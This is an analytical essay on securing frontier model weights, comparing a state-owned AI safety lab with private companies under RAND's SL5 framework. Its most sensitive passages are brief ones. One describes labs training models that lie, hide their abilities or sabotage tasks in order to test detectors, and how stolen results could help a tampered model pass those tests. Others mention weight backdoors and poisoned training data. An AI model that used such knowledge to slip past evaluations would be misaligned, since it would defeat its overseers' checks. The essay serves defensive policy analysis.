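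Newer US–China talks don't seem to fill the gap. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), although American officials had announced plans for a line to report AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to share good practice in testing models before release, as reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Neither source mentions a promise not to steal weights.

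The incident line could make a state lab easier to target. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that existing AI safety institutions might house the technical staff who run it, which seems sensible because they would understand the incidents. If a state lab took on that job, some of its experts would be in regular contact with Chinese officials, who would quickly learn their names and what they worked on.

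### What a thief would want from a state lab

Foreign spies would most obviously target a state lab for a capable model, but the lab might not have one. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AI Security Institute at almost $90 million. The American centre's budget would cover less than a fifth of the reported cost of training GPT-4, a model from 2023. The British institute's budget would just about cover that cost if it spent nothing on other work for a year.

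A lab with a budget of this size would train models well behind the frontier, and a foreign service that wanted the best available model would do better to steal from a company. A government that seriously wanted frontier models would have to spend far more, and its models would be more worth stealing as they improved. The lab would also become a much better target if companies deposited their weights there for testing, since a thief could then take several frontier models from one place.

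Some of a safety lab's holdings would be valuable even if its own models were poor. The lab would probably keep versions of models without safeguards. These would matter less to a foreign intelligence service than to a terrorist group, because a state with its own AI engineers could remove the safeguards from an ordinary stolen model.

The lab might also deliberately train models to lie, hide their abilities or sabotage tasks, then check whether its tests catch the behavior. Such a model would be a bad product, but a thief could study which deceptions the tests detected and which they missed. That would help a state get a tampered model past those tests.

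The most valuable holding might be records of unpublished flaws in companies' models. A lab that tests these models finds ways around their safeguards before the companies have fixed them, much as the NSA knew about a flaw in Windows before Microsoft did. One theft could expose products from every company whose models the lab had tested. A traffic cap that delays the theft of weights for months would barely delay the theft of these records, because the files would be small. At 1 megabit per second, 100 megabytes of test reports would take about 13 minutes to transfer.

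*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, suggests that companies could announce that their weights contain hidden backdoors. A thief would then be afraid to use a stolen copy, whether or not the announcement was true. If the state lab had examined those weights closely, a thief might learn from its notes which companies were bluffing.

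Finally, a rival government would want to know what the lab's own government intended to do. The lab's reports to ministers or the White House would show which abilities worried officials, how close they thought a dangerous model was, and perhaps whether they planned to restrict such a model or use it. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials value talks with China partly for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. China presumably values the talks for the same reason, and it might learn more from stolen email than from a diplomat.

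Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe spying as the first step towards sabotage. Once an intelligence service learns how a rival's project works, it can persuade an insider to tamper with the weights or have hackers quietly spoil the training. A state lab would need to protect its models from changes as well as from copying.

Much of this appeal comes from the lab's work rather than from state ownership. A private testing firm with the same reports on companies' flaws would attract the same spies, and a company that worked closely with the Pentagon would know a good deal about the government's plans. State ownership matters most for knowledge of the government's AI policy, because only a state lab would routinely advise on that policy from the inside.

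### Harder to rob, but attacked more

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these effects against each other. They consider merging all western efforts to build artificial general intelligence into one project, which they expect would work closely with the US government. That project would have fewer security systems that could fail, perhaps fewer models to protect, more money than any one company, and access to the government's best security. All else being equal, they think its weights would be harder to steal.

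But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that all else would be equal. A merged project might provoke more serious attacks, and earlier, before it had finished building its defences. If it grew very large, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. And the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves, without merging them. They conclude that the net effect on theft is unclear, and admit that they aren't security experts.

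They do think a merged project would help more against weak thieves than against China. Better security would shut out most groups entirely, but China has far more resources, and the merger would give it an even stronger reason to use them.

As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose foreign services make four serious attempts a year to steal a company's weights, each with a 3 percent chance of success. The chance that all four fail is 0.97 to the fourth power, or 88.5 percent, so the chance of at least one theft that year is 11.5 percent. Now suppose a state lab is three times as hard to steal from but attracts more attempts.

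| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance that each succeeds | Chance of a theft that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4 | 3% | 11.5% |
| State lab, more attempts | 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| State lab, many more attempts | 15 | 1% | 14.0% |

With these numbers, the state lab is slightly safer than the company if it faces twelve attempts a year and slightly less safe if it faces thirteen. When each attempt is this unlikely to succeed, a lab that is three times as hard to rob can face roughly three times as many attempts at the same overall risk.

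The state lab can lose its advantage to stronger attacks as well as more frequent ones. At ten attempts a year, the advantage disappears if each attempt's chance of success rises from 1 percent to a little over 1.2 percent. A move from OC4 to OC5 on RAND's scale of attackers could easily raise the chance by more than that.

The arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice the result of one affects the odds of the next. At OPM, the first intruder stole documents about the clearance systems, which may have helped the second one find the files. A lab that catches an intruder can fix the vulnerability, making the next attempt less likely to work. The example shows how the two effects trade off, but nobody knows the real numbers for any lab.

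### Fear of escalation

Putting weights in a state lab might also discourage some attacks. Writing for CSIS, Jacob Wentz argues that spies take a greater risk when they target a laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. Even if they only want a company's AI secrets, the United States might think they are scouting its nuclear systems. It might then retaliate hard against an intrusion that it would otherwise have ignored, perhaps because it wasn't sure who was responsible.

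This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in the record. Hackers have breached the nuclear weapons agency twice since 2020, through SolarWinds and then through SharePoint. Both were broad campaigns that don't seem to have singled out the agency, so the hackers may not have thought about escalation until they were already inside. But they evidently weren't careful enough to avoid the agency. Clapper said in 2015 that such intrusions would continue until there was some kind of penalty, and a vague fear of being misunderstood is a weak penalty.

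The deterrent would also protect only a few places. A civilian safety lab in an office building would get no benefit. Even at Los Alamos, a bribed researcher who copied an AI model would look much less like a nuclear threat than a hacker on the network would, so a cautious intelligence service might bribe a researcher instead. A deterrent that depends on misunderstanding is dangerous for both sides, because a real misunderstanding could start the crisis the deterrent was supposed to prevent.

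### One more target

The project Hadshar and Davidson describe would replace the companies. A state safety lab would more likely work alongside them, which would give a thief one more place to try to steal weights.

In another invented example, five companies have models of similar quality, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that all five keep them is 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77.4 percent, which leaves a 22.6 percent chance of at least one theft. If the government adds a state lab with a comparable model and a 2 percent chance of losing it, the chance of at least one theft rises to 24.2 percent. The lab is much safer than any of the companies, but adding it still makes the theft of a frontier model slightly more likely.

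By contrast, if one state project replaced all five companies, its yearly risk of theft could be as high as 22 percent, more than four times that of each company, and a theft would still be slightly less likely than before. But the example counts all thefts equally, and a merged project would probably have a far better model to lose.

The weak assumption is again that thefts are independent, this time across organisations. All six might use the same Microsoft software or rent computers from the same cloud company, in which case one flaw could expose them all. In the extreme case that the five companies either all lose their weights or all keep them, the chance of at least one theft falls to 5 percent, but a successful thief takes all five models.

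The lab could also lower the companies' risk by drawing attackers away from them. Even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority operations, and one aimed at the state lab might mean one fewer aimed at a company. If this cut each company's yearly risk from 5 percent to about 4.6 percent, the total risk would be the same as it was without the lab. But if the lab proved hard to steal from, an intelligence service that had become interested in frontier models might target the companies instead, raising their risk.

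### Whether any lab could keep out a superpower

These examples assume that security can reduce the risk from a foreign state to a few percent a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this isn't realistic against the strongest states. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them, but not try to secure them against a superpower.

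The paper argues that closing every route would take years of extreme effort and slow down the country that tried it. The country would also have to remove the many researchers who are Chinese nationals or couldn't get a clearance, and move the rest to an isolated site. The researchers it removed would then go abroad to work for somebody else. The paper calls such measures "ineffective, self-destructive" and adds that they would make a rival more likely to attack.

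The paper also argues that if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, its becoming public would be worse than a superpower stealing it. Nobody could take back a public model, and terrorists are much more likely than a government to use it. This is a fair reason to prioritize the threat from terrorists, but a spy agency with poor security could lose its stolen copy, as the NSA lost its hacking tools.

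There is some reason to discount their pessimism. Their larger theory is that superpowers will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that aims at dominance. This works only if the projects stay vulnerable, so a state lab that a superpower couldn't penetrate would be a problem for the theory. They may still be right about the difficulty, but they aren't looking for ways around it.

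The argument is also stronger for research ideas than for weights, because a lab could vet and monitor the few people who handle the raw weights without moving everyone else to a remote desert site.

The point about provoking a rival is harder to answer. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a secret government project to build superintelligence would alarm China, which could see the site by satellite. A safety lab would have different aims, but its data centre would look much the same from above, and heavy secrecy might convince a rival that safety was a cover story. Hendrycks and colleagues propose letting rivals inspect AI projects, perhaps using AI systems that report only whether a site is following agreed limits. Inspections could reduce the need for spying, but a lab would have to be very sure that the inspectors couldn't take the weights.

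## The SL5 standard and protection without state ownership

Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that no lab can yet keep out a superpower, but other specialists are working out what that would require. Their plans are relevant to state ownership because some measures need powers that only a government has, while others need skills found mostly in companies.

### RAND's benchmark

RAND (2024) lists security measures for each of its five levels. SL5 includes everything from the lower levels and adds some drastic requirements. The weights must sit on a network with no link to the outside world, and nobody may go near the machines unsupervised. The lab must make its own hardware and software or buy them from extremely reliable suppliers. It must have no way to recover a lost encryption key, because a thief could use the same method. If something breaks, the lab must leave the service down rather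 than connect an outside device to fix it.

SL5 also calls for eight independent layers of security, up from two at SL3 and four at SL4. The strongest states may know of dozens of unfixed software flaws. An attacker with two such flaws might get through only two layers, but one with fifty could get through many more.

The SL5 benchmark has one large gap, which concerns models in production use. For a company, that means models that answer customers. RAND exempts these models from complete isolation and says that labs need more research before they can run them at SL5. A state lab without customers could avoid this problem, but RAND thought that anyone trying to carry out the full SL5 list would probably need help from the national security agencies.

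### The 2026 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft containing 43 controls in ten families. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as changes to buildings and chips, and assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists AI companies, chip providers, data centre operators and national security leaders among the participants.

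The lab's network would have no connection to the outside world, but it could join several sites, including a city office, through encrypted links. Inside it, small isolated networks called "weight enclaves" would hold the weights and the machines that train or run the model. Each enclave must fit in one building and run only code that the lab has tested and signed, so researchers can't try out new programs there. Hardware limits how much data can leave, and anything over the limit travels on an encrypted drive. The three US weapons laboratories trained a language model together by repeatedly sending one another its weights, which would break these rules unless couriers carried the weights.

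The buildings would follow the US government's rules for SCIFs, which are secure rooms with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, almost no windows, and pairs of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens the computers' stray radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion.

The AI chips would have to protect the weights even if an intruder controlled the computer they were plugged into. They would encrypt all data sent between them, run only signed code and resist physical tampering.

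The draft has five levels of staff vetting, starting with a disclosure form modelled on the one used for US security clearances. Investigators interview people at the top two levels and their references. From the middle level up, staff must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those limits would have covered the two other jobs that Linwei Ding hid from Google, but he could have lied on the form.

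Supply-chain checks include X-raying important components and testing a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. Each link between sites needs two encryption devices from different makers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues also treat training data as a supply an enemy could tamper with. A lab would hold all outside data in a separate area until it had screened the data for hidden attacks on its models.

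### How many people SL5 would confine

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, thinks the strictest rules need to apply to very few AI researchers, which would weaken the objection that researchers won't put up with this kind of security. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, he said even the labs he considered most serious about security gave hundreds of people access to the weights.

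Nevo argues for reducing the number of people with full access. If a lab gives 50 people full access and is 98 percent sure that each would never steal the weights, the chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 percent. With ten people, it is about 82 percent. The 98 percent is an illustration, not a measured rate, but bribes and blackmail could easily lower the real figure for an employee whom a foreign service had targeted.

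Nevo would let most researchers give the model commands that security staff had checked beforehand, or run their own code on a secure server that returned perhaps 100 bits per second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take about 5,000 years to copy. A spy who controlled the allowances of 300 researchers would need about 17 years, or less than two if the spy could compress the weights tenfold. Only people who needed to work freely with the full weights would have to enter a sealed room, and they would leave without any data.

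The 2026 draft is stricter than this. Anyone who uses even the outer network must work in one of the secure rooms, and only staff with the highest level of vetting may enter without an escort. This could put most of a lab's researchers in windowless rooms, many of them under escort. The rules are stricter partly because they protect research ideas as well as weights. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how many of the SCIF rules a lab would need if it cared mainly about weights and encryption keys. A state safety lab that intended to publish its research could probably follow fewer of the rules.

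### Parts that don't exist yet

No chip on the market meets the draft's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor to help keep their memory private, and chip makers don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced systems for running a model in protected hardware depend on dozens of components, any of which can expose the weights if it has a flaw. The missing features have to go into a chip's design before manufacture, so a lab that wants them in 2029 has to start persuading chip makers now.

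Signed code also has a loophole, because an intruder might combine permitted operations, each harmless on its own, to smuggle out data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two possible defences but don't know whether either would work for training or research.

No one can reliably detect training data that an enemy has poisoned. The draft standard requires labs to screen for it and to invest in research, which is reasonable, but a lab could comply fully and still miss an attack. It is also unclear whether any encryption device can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states. If none can, training a model across distant sites may be impossible at SL5.

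State ownership would not directly solve any of these problems. Government money and research could help, but a company could use the results just as effectively as a state lab could.

### Who can supply what

The remaining requirements divide fairly clearly between governments and companies.

| Requirement | Who could best supply it |
|---|---|
| Background checks against government records | Government |
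| Warnings about foreign spies' plans and methods | Government |
| Guards who could repel an armed raid | Government |
| Test break-ins that use secret hacking methods | Government |
| The NSA's strongest encryption devices | Government, for itself and its contractors |
| Engineers to build restricted ways of using a model | AI companies |
| Tamper-resistant AI chips | Chip companies, in future |
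| Reliable detection of poisoned data | Nobody yet |

Background checks are probably the most important part of the government's role. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five levels of vetting as the strongest the private sector can feasibly do, but doubt they are enough. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely companies can monitor staff.

Governments don't always do these jobs well. The US government gave Edward Snowden a security clearance, and its intelligence agencies missed the SolarWinds hackers. But a company can't do some of these jobs at all, or can do them only with the government's permission.

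Either a rich AI company or a government could in principle pay for SL5 security. The company could spend billions without asking a legislature, though its shareholders might object. The government would need a budget vote, but it could justify the cost by pointing to the harm a theft would do to people other than the company's customers.

### Nevo's national programme

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year US government programme to build what is missing for SL5. It argues that companies won't do this on their own, because they would bear only part of the harm from a theft and would fall behind rivals if they alone paid for better security.

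Much of the programme is research and technical help. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and to prove mathematically that code does what it should. The government would release some of its anti-tampering technology to chip makers, which it has avoided doing in the past. The Commerce Department would trace the suppliers of AI hardware and software, and the country might stockpile important parts as it does oil.

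Other parts would involve the intelligence agencies in companies' security. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. Companies would have to fix any serious weakness found in these tests quickly. Their staff would get security clearances faster so that officials could warn them about foreign operations. Nevo acknowledges that better vetting may require changes to employment law, and he cites nuclear regulation as a precedent.

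The most ambitious part is a set of extremely secure data centres. The government would begin with small pilot sites that could run models but not train them from scratch. It would then build full-scale sites, which it would own and operate with private partners, as it does with national laboratories. Nevo puts the cost in the tens of billions of dollars; $20 billion is more than 200 times the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute.

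The plan would give labs the option of SL5 without making them use it immediately, so it need not slow them down before a model is dangerous enough to justify it. But turning on the protection later would not secure a copy that a spy had already taken. The plan also involves so many agencies that nobody might be fully in charge, as at OPM. Nevo would have the White House coordinate them, but he also argues that most of the measures would be useful individually, so carrying out only some of them would still help.

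### A state-owned lab

A state-owned lab would have the most direct access to the government's security resources. It could require clearances, post guards and ask the NSA to test its defences.

A state lab would still have to buy its chips and hire scarce engineers, though having a contractor run it, as at Los Alamos, might allow better pay. Enforcing the standard would be harder, because one part of the government would be inspecting another. OPM's auditors could recommend that the agency shut down unauthorised systems, but couldn't force it to. A state lab would need an inspector with the power to stop its work.

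### Companies under a state-set standard

A government could instead leave the weights with companies and require them to meet a standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a second RAND study, examined seven US systems for enforcing security rules, in industries including nuclear, chemicals and health care. They found that four things matter most:

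- a capable body in charge, with enough authority, money and expertise
- clear security requirements
- checks on whether firms meet them, such as audits and incident reports
- penalties for firms that don't.

Where one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. OPM, which was audited but faced no penalties, and Anthem, which could turn its auditors away, are both consistent with this. Mitch and colleagues also recommend scaling the rules to each firm's risk and resources, and asking firms for input when writing them.

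Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches to AI security. A legal mandate would cover every developer of high-risk models, with inspections, government-run break-in tests and the power to suspend a firm's operations. A second approach would apply only to companies that wanted to sell AI to the federal government, and a third would rely on an industry body to certify its members. Under the fourth, companies could voluntarily use government vetting and testing. Mitch and colleagues rate the mandate highest for security and compliance, but they also consider it the heaviest burden on industry. They think it has the best chance of enforcing defences against foreign states. These ratings are judgements about systems that nobody has tried with AI, so they are better evidence about incentives than about results.

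A mandate can make companies spend more on security, but it can't give them powers they lack. If the law required SL5 tomorrow, no company could comply, because the necessary chips don't exist and private vetting isn't good enough. The government would have to lend companies its investigators and testers as well as write the rules.

A mandate would also need independent checks. Under the 2026 draft, a company's own security chief can approve its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may give much less assurance than government approval.

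### Company weights in state-secured data centres

In Nevo's proposed data centres, the government would provide the building, guards and counterintelligence, while the company would train the model and supply most of the engineers. OpenAI's o3 already runs under a somewhat similar arrangement on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos, but OpenAI trained the model elsewhere and kept other copies.

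The main weakness of this arrangement is the copies of the weights kept outside the secure site. Nevo would use the pilot sites partly as emergency storage for models that turn out to be dangerous after training. By then, someone might already have copied the weights from the company's own systems. The company could avoid this by training the model at the secure site and keeping every copy there, but it would have to give up ordinary public access. The 2026 draft is mainly meant for such a case, in which a company uses its best model internally to do AI research.

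Shared responsibility is another risk. If the government controlled physical access and the company ran the software, each might assume the other was watching for insider threats. The company would also have to trust the government not to take the weights for its own purposes, and might hold back its best model if it didn't.

### Does it take a government project?

Situational Awareness, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known argument that companies can't manage this alone. He expected China to make stealing advanced AI its top intelligence priority once it understood the technology's importance. He wrote that defending against that "will only be possible with government help".

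Aschenbrenner also reported a stronger claim from an unnamed security expert, who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme if they were its first priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project could reduce the chance of theft to below 10%.

Aschenbrenner argued that only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten to imprison leakers and draw on the NSA's experience with foreign hackers. He conceded that the government's security record was imperfect. He thought that the data centres where a model is trained and those where it runs would need equal protection, but that companies would be tempted to guard the latter less.

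His claim that companies need government help looks right. RAND and the SL5 task force reached much the same view, and they consulted many people from the companies. The claim about a government project is much weaker, since it rests on one anonymous estimate with no published reasoning.

Most of the powers Aschenbrenner lists don't depend on who owns the weights. He compares AI secrets to the designs of the B-21 bomber and the Columbia-class submarine, but private companies build both, with cleared staff under government security rules. The NSA can test a company's network if the company agrees or the law requires it. Courts already imprison people who steal from private firms, and Congress could lengthen sentences for stealing weights. So the government could protect several private projects without merging them, as Hadshar and Davidson also argue.

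Aschenbrenner argues that a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security may lose to its rivals, although the country would be better off if every company accepted it. A rule that binds all the companies would solve this problem as well as merging them into a single project would.

The comparison with defence contractors has limits. A bomber has one main customer, which pays for the security and doesn't need the design online, while an AI company has millions of customers and hires from around the world. Aschenbrenner also worried about research ideas, which he thought needed protection sooner than weights. A later RAND report also describes such ideas as much harder to contain. A government project might restrict its researchers' lives more tightly than a group of companies could, though the Manhattan Project did this and still lost its most important ideas.

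Protecting several companies would cost more than protecting one project. Each company would need its own secure rooms, and investigators, who already take months to complete a clearance, would have to vet several workforces. Housing the companies' models in one guarded data centre would save money, but a single intruder could then reach all of them.
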